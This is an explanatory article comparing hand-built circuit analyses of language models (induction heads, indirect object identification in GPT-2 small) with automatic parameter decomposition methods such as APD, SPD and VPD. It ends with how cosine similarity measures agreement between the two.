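# How far automatic weight decompositions agree with hand-built circuit analyses

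## Two ways to describe what a network's weights do

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which computations a trained neural network performs, and how. Researchers start from the network's weights, the numbers set by training. A language model has millions to trillions of weights, arranged in matrices, and the arrangement doesn't show what any of them is for.

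Researchers explain what a network's weights do in two broad ways. In a hand-built circuit analysis, people pick one behaviour, trace it through the network part by part and write down what each part does. In an automatic decomposition, people train a second algorithm to split the network into many simple parts, few of which matter on any given input, and interpret the parts afterwards. Both methods produce claims about the same weights, so the claims ought to match. Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real language model, so comparing these claims is one of the few checks available.

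### Weights, activations and attention heads

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from its weights and an input, so they change with the input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, every layer then adds its result to the vector at each token position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because all layers exchange information through it. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds a vector back.

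Two kinds of layer alternate. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, through a wide row of units, the neurons. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs independently. Each head has a query, a key, a value and an output matrix, and these pair up into two products. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at the receiving position and $x_j$ for the stream at a source position, which may be any position up to and including $i$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head computes

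$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j .$$

A softmax turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves from there. Elhage and colleagues use this separation by recording the attention weights in one run and holding them fixed in a second. The output of a simplified model with only attention layers then becomes a linear function of its input tokens.

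The products are better to study than the individual matrices, which are partly arbitrary. Multiplying $W_V$ by any invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse leaves the head's behaviour unchanged. Rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream in a consistent way also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a single coordinate of the stream has no meaning of its own.

When a head that attends to the previous token processes the text "The cat sat", its QK circuit at the position of "sat" gives the highest score to the position one step back, because position information enters the queries and keys. The head therefore puts most of its attention on "cat", and its OV circuit copies some information about "cat" into the stream at "sat". Elhage and colleagues found such a head in the first layer of a two-layer model, along with second-layer heads that depend on it, which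 they named induction heads. When "cat" appears again later in the text, the induction heads match it against the copied information, attend to "sat" and raise the probability that "sat" comes next.

### How researchers analyse a circuit by hand

The account of induction heads describes a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the routine researchers follow to find one. They choose a behaviour, build a set of prompts that elicits it, and choose a metric for how well the model performs it. They decide on a level of detail, such as whole heads and MLP layers, and treat the model as a graph of those units. Then they disrupt the connections one at a time and keep those the behaviour needs. They may repeat the process with a slightly different dataset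 or level of detail until they are satisfied with the explanation.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied these steps to GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their main measure is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, which averages 3.56 over 100,000 examples. To find the heads that act directly on the output, they replaced the direct contribution of one head at a time with the contribution that head makes on a sentence with three unrelated names. The measure fell sharply for three heads in the late layers.

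That result identifies the heads but doesn't explain what they do. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at the attention patterns and found that the heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To study the weights, they passed names through each head's OV matrix, as if the head had attended to nothing else, and checked whether the same name was among the five most likely output tokens. It was in over 95% of samples for these heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Based on this evidence, they called the three heads "name mover heads" and then looked for earlier heads that influence where these heads attend.

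Attention heads commonly copy tokens, and there is more than one way to test for this. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, treated as a map from input tokens to output tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own probability. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

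Most of these analyses use ablation, which means removing or shrinking a part of the network to see what changes. The results depend on what replaces the part. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero, an arbitrary value that later layers were not trained to handle, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. If those sentences contain unrelated names, mean ablation removes the information about which name a head was passing on but keeps the information that it was a name.

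### Why researchers wanted automatic methods

Work of this kind is slow, but part of it is easy to automate. Several algorithms now perform the removal step, which is a search over tens of thousands of connections. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a reinforcement-learning agent for this step, states that it automates only the search and leaves open what each component computes. Such tools return a shorter list of heads and layers, which people still have to interpret.

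A deeper difficulty is that heads and neurons may be the wrong units. A neuron is called polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Heads have the same problem. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its clearest previous-token head, head 1 in layer 1, places only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The head also takes part in a separate behaviour involving syntax boundaries such as commas, brackets and line breaks, so the name "previous-token head" is accurate but leaves out much of what it does.

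The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than a layer has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. For example, a layer with one dimension can store two features by representing one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. A decoder can recover the first by discarding negative values, and the second by flipping the sign before doing the same. This fails only when both features are present together, which seldom happens if both are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the two features become rarer, a decoder that discards negative values recovers nearly all of their variation, while every linear decoder misses at least half.

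The idea comes from small artificial networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) expects the mixture of single-meaning and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but expresses much less confidence that the geometry will. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular features also produce them if the feature directions do not line up with the neurons. In both cases, someone who inspects neurons one at a time will miss the features.

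### Dictionaries of activations and decompositions of weights

The most widely used automatic methods are used to find features in the activations. A sparse dictionary is a large, learned set of directions whose weighted sum rebuilds the activations. Only a few directions are active on any given input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary at one place in the model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), many features found this way have a much more unified meaning than single neurons, and interventions have shown that some influence the model's behaviour.

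An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but reveals little about the weights on either side. The interpretability company Goodfire gives the example of a "Paris feature". Someone can know that a model has one without knowing how the model builds it from simpler parts or what the model then uses it to compute. A transcoder partly fills this gap. It is a sparse replacement for a whole layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input, so it describes a computation as well as a state. But it performs that computation with its own weights, in a different mathematical form from the original layer. Braun and colleagues object that this makes it hard to relate the explanation to the model's own parameters, or to use it to edit the model precisely.

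Parameter decomposition starts from the weights themselves. In the versions that matter most here, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, exactly or nearly:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top .$$

Each piece, called a subcomponent, reads one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$. Given an input $x$, it outputs $u_c$ multiplied by the number $v_c^\top x$. Subcomponents from several matrices may combine into a larger parameter component. Singular value decomposition is a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces. A later version of the paper by Braun and colleagues, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), names two differences between it and parameter decomposition. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces than the rank of the matrix, which leaves room for features in superposition, and it selects pieces by their effect on the rest of the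 network. Training favours pieces that the model doesn't need on most inputs.

The two families overlap more than these descriptions suggest. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation of parameter decomposition. Their method learns activation features and weight components together because, they argue, one cannot tell from the weights alone which of their possible parts the model uses on real text.

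### Three kinds of agreement

Two descriptions of the same weights can agree in three ways, and they can agree in one way but not another. They can agree on direction or location by identifying the same head, the same matrix or the same vector within it. They can agree on functional role, such as "attends to the previous token". They can also agree on the effect of removal, which means that ablating the part named in one description changes the model in the same way as ablating its counterpart in the other.

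In the model that Braun and colleagues decomposed, for example, the traditional description places the previous-token behaviour in head 1 of layer 1. Their decomposition attributes it to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on more than 96% of tokens. Both have their largest weights in head 1, but they also have substantial weights in other heads. This is possible because the model stores the query matrices of all six heads in a layer as one tall matrix, so the write direction of a single subcomponent has a segment for each head, and nothing forces the other five segments to be zero. The role is the same in both descriptions, but the location is a single head in the first and a pair of directions spread over several heads in the second.

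Removing the pair also has a different effect from removing head 1. When Braun and colleagues removed the pair's contribution from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been strong or moderate. Removing head 1 cannot do this, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and the others would be unaffected. It would also remove whatever else head 1 does. The comparison is limited because the traditional label here rests on an average attention pattern, which is far less than a full hand-built analysis.

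The effect of removing a part may not match its role, even within a single analysis. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that normally do not move the name to the output but start doing so when the regular name movers are removed. A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a part had no role, since another part may have compensated for its loss.

### Why neither description can be assumed true

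Matching a model's behaviour well does not establish how the model works. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer, meaning that copying in those units' activations from another input makes the output follow that input. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Two networks trained on the same task may therefore differ inside, so a comparison of two methods has to apply both to the same trained network.

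Two sound analyses of the same network can find different circuits because they use different criteria. Wang and colleagues tried to include every head that takes part in the name task in GPT-2 small, and they list 26. He and colleagues list only the smallest set that passes the transplant test, and they find that three heads suffice for the same task in the same model. If an algorithm had produced one of these lists, a reader could easily have mistaken the difference for a failure of the algorithm.

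Hand-built analyses also have faults. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit fails the most demanding test they set for it. They never intervened on MLP layers in their main experiments, although the model cannot do the task when all MLP layers after the first are removed. Elhage and colleagues had to correct a published diagram of how heads feed one another because a bug in their software library had distorted it.

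Automatic methods have these problems too. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features. Weight decompositions are ambiguous partly because the same matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces built on the horizontal and vertical axes, but any other perpendicular pair of unit vectors would work as well. The matrix alone doesn't determine which split to use, so the method needs another criterion. In parameter decomposition, that criterion is the training objective, and Braun and colleagues say they are not confident they have chosen the best one.

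## How parameter decomposition finds its parts, and why the answer is not unique

Recall that any pair of perpendicular axes splits the two-by-two identity matrix into two rank-one pieces. A small calculation shows how much the pieces from two such splits can differ. Start with the axes $e_1=(1,0)$ and $e_2=(0,1)$. Turning both axes by 45 degrees gives $f_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $f_2=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. Then

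$$I = e_1e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

$$I = f_1f_1^\top + f_2f_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both sums are exact, but their pieces differ. Written as lists of four numbers, the first pieces of the two sums are $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$. Both have norm 1 and their dot product is 0.5, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. The other three pairings give the same value, so two people could each split the matrix exactly without any piece from one split matching a piece from the other more closely than that.

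Larger matrices can be split in more ways. Suppose $W=UV^\top$, where each piece is a column of $U$ times the transpose of the matching column of $V$. Replacing $U$ with $UA$ and $V^\top$ with $A^{-1}V^\top$ still gives $W$ for every invertible matrix $A$. Using more pieces than the rank of the matrix allows still more splits. For example, the two-by-two identity is also two-thirds of the sum of three rank-one pieces $uu^\top$, where the unit vectors $u$ point 120 degrees apart.

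The choice between the two splits depends mostly on the inputs. Suppose every input lies along $e_1$ or $e_2$. With the first split, an input along $e_1$ needs only the piece $e_1e_1^\top$, because the other piece multiplies it to zero. With the second split, it needs both pieces, because each contributes half of the output. A preference for few pieces per input therefore selects the first split. If the inputs point in all directions, both splits need both pieces for almost every input, and the preference does not favor either split. The methods below all start from some version of this preference but differ in how they decide whether an input needs a piece.

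### Attribution-based decomposition

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, January 2025) splits all of a network's weights at once. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, join the weights into one vector $\theta^*$ and look for parameter components $P_1,\dots,P_C$, each with as many entries as $\theta^*$, that add up to it. A component can therefore span any number of layers. They give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, and contend that a single vector in weight space still implements this fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs that use the fact, while removing the vector should change nothing on other inputs.

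APD trains the components with three loss terms. The faithfulness term is the mean squared difference between $\theta^*$ and $\sum_c P_c$. For the minimality term, APD first estimates how much each component matters on each input. It does this by gradient attribution, which uses derivatives to predict how the output would respond to a small change in that component. It then sums only the $k$ components with the highest estimates, runs the network with that sum as its weights, and trains the output to match the original. In some experiments, APD also trains this reduced network to match some of the original hidden activations, because the components could otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

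The third term favours simple components. The singular values $\lambda$ of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the number of nonzero values is its rank. APD penalises

$$\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p, \qquad 0<p<1,$$

where $l$ runs over the weight matrices and $m$ over the singular values of each. This stands in for counting ranks, which is hard to optimise directly, and it discourages components that spread over more layers or directions than they need.

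The design has practical drawbacks. A decomposition into 1,000 components takes as much memory as 1,000 copies of the network. The user has to choose $k$, the number of components that an input is supposed to use, and nobody knows that number for a language model. Gradient attributions are also often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

### Stochastic decomposition and causal importance

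*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all of these problems. Its method, SPD, uses rank-one subcomponents of individual matrices, which need far less memory than whole-network components. It replaces both the attributions and the fixed $k$ with a learned quantity, causal importance.

The causal importance $g_c(x)$ of subcomponent $c$ on input $x$ is a number from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that removing all or any fraction of the subcomponent leaves the model's output on that input unchanged, and a value of 1 means that removing any fraction changes it. Measuring causal importance directly would take far too many runs of the model, so SPD trains a small helper network for each subcomponent to predict its importance from $v_c^\top a$, where $a$ is the activation vector entering the matrix.

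Training tests the predictions by acting on them. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \bigl(1-g_c(x)\bigr)\,r_c ,$$

with $r_c$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the predicted importance is 1, the mask has to be 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If it is 0.3, the mask can fall anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The masked pieces form new matrices $W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top$, and the loss is the difference between the model's output with $W'$ and with $W$. On its own, this loss would have a useless solution in which every importance is 1 and no mask ever removes anything. SPD therefore adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$, which pushes importance down wherever the output can bear it. Another term keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original matrix.

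Splitting one needed piece into two doesn't reduce the penalty, since the output then depends on both halves and both have importance near 1. Sparse dictionaries, by contrast, tend to show feature splitting, where several narrower features replace one broad one as the dictionary grows. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a layer that computes only a linear map. A transcoder can describe that layer with more and more specialised parts, and its reconstruction and sparsity scores keep improving.

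Because the pieces must add up to the weights, a matrix cannot always be split into one self-sufficient rank-one piece per feature. For example, five features could be stored as unit-length directions $d_1,\dots,d_5$ in a two-dimensional space, followed by an identity matrix. To handle its feature without help, a rank-one piece must have the form $d_kh_k^\top$ with $h_k^\top d_k=1$. The diagonal entries of each such piece sum to 1, so those of all five sum to 5. The diagonal of the two-by-two identity sums to 2, so the five pieces cannot add up to it. In a toy network of this type, Bushnaq and colleagues found two subcomponents for the identity, as expected.

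Those two subcomponents are still not unique. Both are important on almost every input, but so are the two subcomponents of any rotated split, so the penalty is the same for every rotation. The objective determines the number of subcomponents and their sum, but not the individual subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, call the values of individual subcomponents meaningless in such cases and see no reason to expect two training runs to agree on them. This may be common in language models. A head that copies tokens acts roughly like an identity matrix on the directions that encode those tokens, and if there are more tokens than dimensions, the argument about the diagonal applies to it too.

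### Adversarial decomposition

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) is the method behind the four-layer language model discussed in the previous section. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, dated April 2026 and released as a preprint in October 2026, applies it to the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices and leaves the embedding matrices whole. For each matrix,

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_cv_c^\top + \Delta, \qquad \Delta := W-\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_cv_c^\top .$$

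The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact throughout training. It can have any rank, so part of the model's computation could end up there unexplained. VPD prevents this by fixing the causal importance of $\Delta$ at 0, so that removing any fraction of it has to be harmless, and by penalising the squares of its entries.

A single transformer now predicts the causal importance of all 38,912 subcomponents together. It receives the activations entering all 24 matrices and, unlike the language model, can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as in the model under study. "Importance" in VPD is thus this transformer's prediction, and its accuracy depends on how well the transformer was trained. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lists a better predictor among its goals for future work.

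The minimality penalty averages over a batch of $B$ sequences with $T$ tokens each:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t,c}\bigl|g_{b,t,c}\bigr|^p .$$

During training, the exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4, which increases the penalty on small importances. An importance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the sum at the start and about 0.4 at the end, when the penalty is closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. The finished decomposition uses 9,972 subcomponents across the data, and an average token position needs 205 of them.

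Minimality has a gap. Two unrelated computations can sometimes fit into one rank-one piece, for instance if they write to the same direction and the model never needs both at once. The merged piece then costs no more than two separate ones would. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes signs of this problem: some subcomponents appeared to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activation pointed along $v_c$ and the other when it pointed against it. To separate such pairs, VPD adds a frequency penalty,

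$$\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{c} s_c\log_2(1+s_c), \qquad s_c=\sum_{b,t}\bigl|g_{b,t,c}\bigr|^p ,$$

which grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a subcomponent is important. In a batch of 1,024 tokens, a subcomponent with importance 1 on 512 of them costs about 4.5. Two subcomponents with importance 1 on 256 tokens each cost about 4.0 together. The minimality penalty is 0.5 in both cases, so only the frequency penalty favours the split. It cannot settle the rotated identity, however, because there both pieces are important on every token whichever way the axes point.

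### Why VPD tests every permitted ablation

An ablation is "permitted" if no mask falls below the causal importance of its subcomponent. VPD aims for a decomposition in which the output survives all of them:

$$f\bigl(x\mid W'(r)\bigr)\approx f(x\mid W)\quad\text{for all } r\in[0,1]^{C+1},$$

with one entry of $r$ for each subcomponent and one for $\Delta$, at every matrix and token position. A weaker and more familiar test removes all the unimportant parts together and checks the output once.

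The two tests can give different results when parts cancel. Suppose that on some input, part A raises the score of a token by 3 and part B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the weaker test passes with both marked as unimportant. But removing A alone lowers the score by 3, and removing half of A lowers it by 1.5. The stricter test therefore requires both parts to be marked as important.

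Decompositions that have nothing to do with the network can also pass a single test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* constructs one by inventing a separate component for each training input. Each component produces the right output for its own input, and has importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more component, which is never marked as important, makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition is exact, uses one component per input and reproduces every training output, but it is a lookup table that can be built without examining the network's internals. The stricter test rejects it because, on each input, that test allows any mixture of the other inputs' components to be switched on, and those components were not built to leave the output unchanged.

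Good reconstruction under a single fixed ablation appears easy to achieve. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that training directly on the case where each mask equals its causal importance gives almost perfect reconstruction, without any sign that the decomposition has captured more of the model's computation.

The stricter requirement also lets explanations of single inputs be combined. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the output on $x_1$ and another explains the output on $x_2$. For either input, ablating everything outside the union of the two sets is permitted, so the union must reproduce both outputs. A hand-built circuit is usually meant to cover a whole family of prompts, so a decomposition needs something like this property to be compared with it at the same scale.

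Running every permitted ablation is impossible because a typical position has about 9,800 unimportant subcomponents, and turning each one fully on or fully off already gives around $2^{9800}$ patterns. SPD samples ablations at random, which mostly tests the average case, whereas adversarial masking searches for the worst case. An optimiser adjusts the numbers $r_c$ by gradient ascent to increase the output error, and clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. The subcomponents and the importance predictor then train against the masks it finds.

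Adversarial masks can change the output far more than random ones. If 9,000 unimportant pieces each shift a token's score by 0.001, half of them up and half down, their effects cancel when all are present. Independent random masks typically shift the score by about 0.03, while masks that keep every upward piece and remove every downward one shift it by 4.5. Consistent with this, VPD's developers found that a decomposition trained without adversarial masks fails badly when they search for harmful combinations.

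The same arithmetic shows that the search can be too strict. When a network stores circuits in superposition, inactive circuits cause some interference, which is normally small because positive and negative contributions cancel. An unrestricted search could choose values of $r_c$ for a single input that keep only the contributions of one sign, and so break a decomposition that most people would accept. For evaluation, VPD therefore uses one set of $r_c$ for a whole batch, which limits the search to faults that recur across inputs. During training, it keeps a separate set of values for each place in the batch, carries them over from one batch to the next, and improves them with three update steps each time. It is still an open question how robust a decomposition should be, and the published one is robust only to a limited search.

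### Grouping subcomponents into components

Rank-one pieces of single matrices are convenient to train, but a mechanism may consist of several such pieces. Grouping them can change how closely two decompositions match. In the rotated identity, the individual pieces are arbitrary, but each pair sums to the same matrix. Two decompositions with a best cosine of 0.5 between pieces therefore have a cosine of 1 between groups.

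Bushnaq and colleagues could group the subcomponents of their toy networks by inspection. VPD has an explicit procedure that looks for the shortest description of which parts the model uses where. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, choosing with some randomness among the cheapest merges, to lower the cost

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\bigl(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\bigr).$$

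Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of token positions where at least one member of group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of rank-one pieces in the group. The first term is the number of bits needed to name a group each time it is in use. The second is a penalty for having to look at all the pieces in the group.

The person who runs the procedure sets $\alpha$, which determines how often two subcomponents must occur together to count as one part. The procedure merges two equally common subcomponents if $\alpha$ is below $\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$, where $q$ is the share of one subcomponent's uses that coincide with the other's and $k$ is the number of groups. With 10,000 groups, subcomponents that coincide half the time merge if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6, and those that coincide 90% of the time merge if it is below about 60. VPD's developers did not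 tune $\alpha$ carefully and rarely used the groups in their analyses, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable already.

The procedure also misses important parts that span token positions, because it counts only how often subcomponents are important at the same position. For example, an induction head matches a query at one position with a key at an earlier one, so its query and key subcomponents may never be counted together, although a person tracing the circuit by hand would group them immediately.

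Grouping doesn't make the decomposition unique either. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so the write directions of query and key subcomponents can rotate together without changing the scores. Adversarial masks should discourage this, because a partly masked key matrix still has to work with the original query matrix. But Vigouroux and Sharkey find that the write directions in these two matrices are less consistent than other directions, which suggests that some of this rotation remains.

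### Three variants with other objectives

Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) drops the requirement that the parts add up to the weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients instead. For each input they pick another input at random, take the model's output on it as a reference $y_r$, and compute $G=\nabla_W D(f(x,W),y_r)$. This gradient shows how small changes in each weight would move the output towards or away from the reference. L3D learns a set of low-rank directions in weight space such that a few of them rebuild the gradient:

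$$G\approx V^{\text{out}}\Lambda V^{\text{in}}G .$$

$V^{\text{in}}$ converts the gradient into one coordinate per learned direction, $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest coordinates, and $V^{\text{out}}$ converts back.

A part in L3D is therefore a direction in which changing the weights affects some inputs and not others. It has no natural size, and its sign is arbitrary because moving the weights either way along it describes the same direction. Any comparison with a piece of an actual weight matrix therefore has to ignore the sign. The reference output is also a choice. Chrisman and colleagues considered a uniform output and the average output before settling on the model's output on another sample. The uniform output does not reflect what the model normally produces, and the average may resemble no real output. Chrisman and colleagues found that all three seemed to work in early toy tests,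 but did not test the choice rigorously.

Targeted parameter decomposition (tPD, July 2026) keeps VPD's adversarial masks but explains only chosen inputs. Running an ordinary decomposition on a few prompts is not enough, as Vigouroux and Sharkey point out. Those prompts produce activations in only some directions, and in all other directions the pieces can take any values without affecting the training loss. Removing such a piece may then disrupt unrelated text. Their method trains on two streams, the target prompts and general text, with the matrix

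$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top+m_\Delta\Bigl(W-\sum_c u_cv_c^\top\Bigr).$$

On target prompts, an adversarial search chooses all the masks, including $m_\Delta$, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output on their own. On general text, $m_\Delta$ stays at 1. The term in brackets, which VPD is designed to keep small, therefore comes to hold everything the target prompts don't need. The minimality penalty still applies to subcomponents that are important on general text, which discourages them from interfering there.

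With this method, even the number of parts depends on the inputs. In the toy network with five features and an identity matrix, targeting one feature returns a single rank-one slice of the identity, while targeting three returns the whole rank-two matrix.

Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD, September 2026) uses the activations to choose among possible splits. Ideally, Cao and colleagues would measure how removing each weight piece changes each activation feature, or how removing each feature changes the use of each piece, and then train for few strong links. With the 24,576 pieces and as many features that they use for one GPT-2 matrix, that would mean about 600 million pairs at every training step. They build the link into the method's structure instead. A sparse encoder reads the residual stream, and its coordinate $c$ has two jobs: it represents activation feature $c$,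 and it switches weight piece $c$ on or off. The training loss is

$$\Bigl\|Wx-\sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\,\bigl\|R-\hat R\bigr\|^2 ,$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if feature $c$ is active and 0 otherwise, $R$ is the residual-stream activation and $\hat R$ is its reconstruction from the same features.

ASPD leaves out the requirement that the pieces sum to $W$ and the losses based on ablation. Cao and colleagues tried adding them and found mixed or negative effects on their own measures. ASPD's first term measures each piece's effect on the output of its own matrix, while VPD measures its effect on the output of the whole model. A piece whose output later layers don't use can therefore be necessary in ASPD but useless in VPD.

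### The choices that people make

Researchers choose the shape of a part, the strength of the sparsity pressure, the inputs and the quantity to reproduce, so the network alone does not determine any of these objectives.

| Method | Shape of a part | Sparsity setting | Inputs | What the parts must reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APD | Vector over all weights, with a penalty on rank | Number of active components, $k$ | Training data | Final output, sometimes hidden activations |
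| SPD | Rank one, one matrix | Weight of the importance penalty | Training data | Final output under random masks |
| VPD | Rank one, one matrix, optional grouping | Weights of the importance and frequency penalties | General text | Final output under random and adversarial masks |
| L3D | Low-rank direction over all weights | Share of directions kept | Pairs of samples | Gradient of the difference between two outputs |
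| tPD | Rank one, plus a catch-all | Weight of the importance penalty | Chosen prompts plus general text | Final output, without the catch-all on chosen prompts |
| ASPD | Rank one, tied to a feature | Average number of active features | General text | Output of the matrix and the residual stream |

Each subcomponent has rank one, which limits how well it can match a hand-built account regardless of training. A hand-built analysis usually names whole heads, and in the four-layer model a head's OV matrix can have rank 128. If that matrix's 128 nonzero singular values are equal, its cosine with any rank-one matrix is at most $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.09. A low score between a head and a subcomponent can therefore result from the difference in rank alone.

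The number of parts a decomposition finds depends on the sparsity pressure. In SPD's toy experiments, too little pressure produced several parts for one feature, and too much split a matrix that should have stayed whole. APD had divided a matrix of the same type into 100 components, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of $k$. Such errors can be detected in toy networks because the correct decomposition is known. For a language model, VPD's penalties are tuned by checking how many subcomponents are active and how well the output is preserved under adversarial masks. These checks can rule out bad settings, but they don't establish a single correct number of parts.

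The choice of inputs can have a larger effect than either. On the two prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the full VPD decomposition of the four-layer model activates 1,708 subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey's decomposition of the same model, targeted at just these prompts, has 77. One reason is that if two pieces always occur together in constant proportion on the target prompts, they can merge into one rank-one piece without penalty. A decomposition based on general text would separate them. Hand-built analyses usually rely on narrow prompt sets too, such as the sentence templates of the indirect object task, so the boundaries between their parts may be more like those of a targeted decomposition than a full one.

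Which effects count depends on the choice of divergence. VPD compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The hand-built analysis of the indirect object task compares only the scores of two names. A part that raises both names equally has no effect on that comparison, but it can have a large effect on the divergence because it takes probability away from every other token. Conversely, if both names are very unlikely, a part can reverse their order and barely change the distribution.

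The minimality penalty also introduces a bias. If two mechanisms can each do a job alone, it favours keeping one and marking the other as unneeded. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of such hidden duplicates in a decomposition targeted at CSS, the code that styles web pages. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a similar case. Researchers looking by hand for every contributing head will list them, but training a decomposition to use as few parts as possible rewards leaving them out.

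## How agreement is measured, and what a cosine similarity can miss

To compare a hand-built analysis with a decomposition of the same weights, researchers must decide which parts of the two accounts correspond and how close a pair must be to count as a match. They usually use cosine similarity for both decisions. The score can be low when the accounts agree and high when they don't, so it needs some interpretation.

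### From vectors to matrices

The cosine similarity of two vectors is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The Frobenius cosine similarity treats two matrices of the same shape as long vectors:

$$\cos_F(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F},$$

where $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two rank-one pieces, the sum in the numerator factors into $(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v')$, and so

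$$\cos_F(uv^\top,u'v'^\top)=\cos(u,u')\,\cos(v,v').$$

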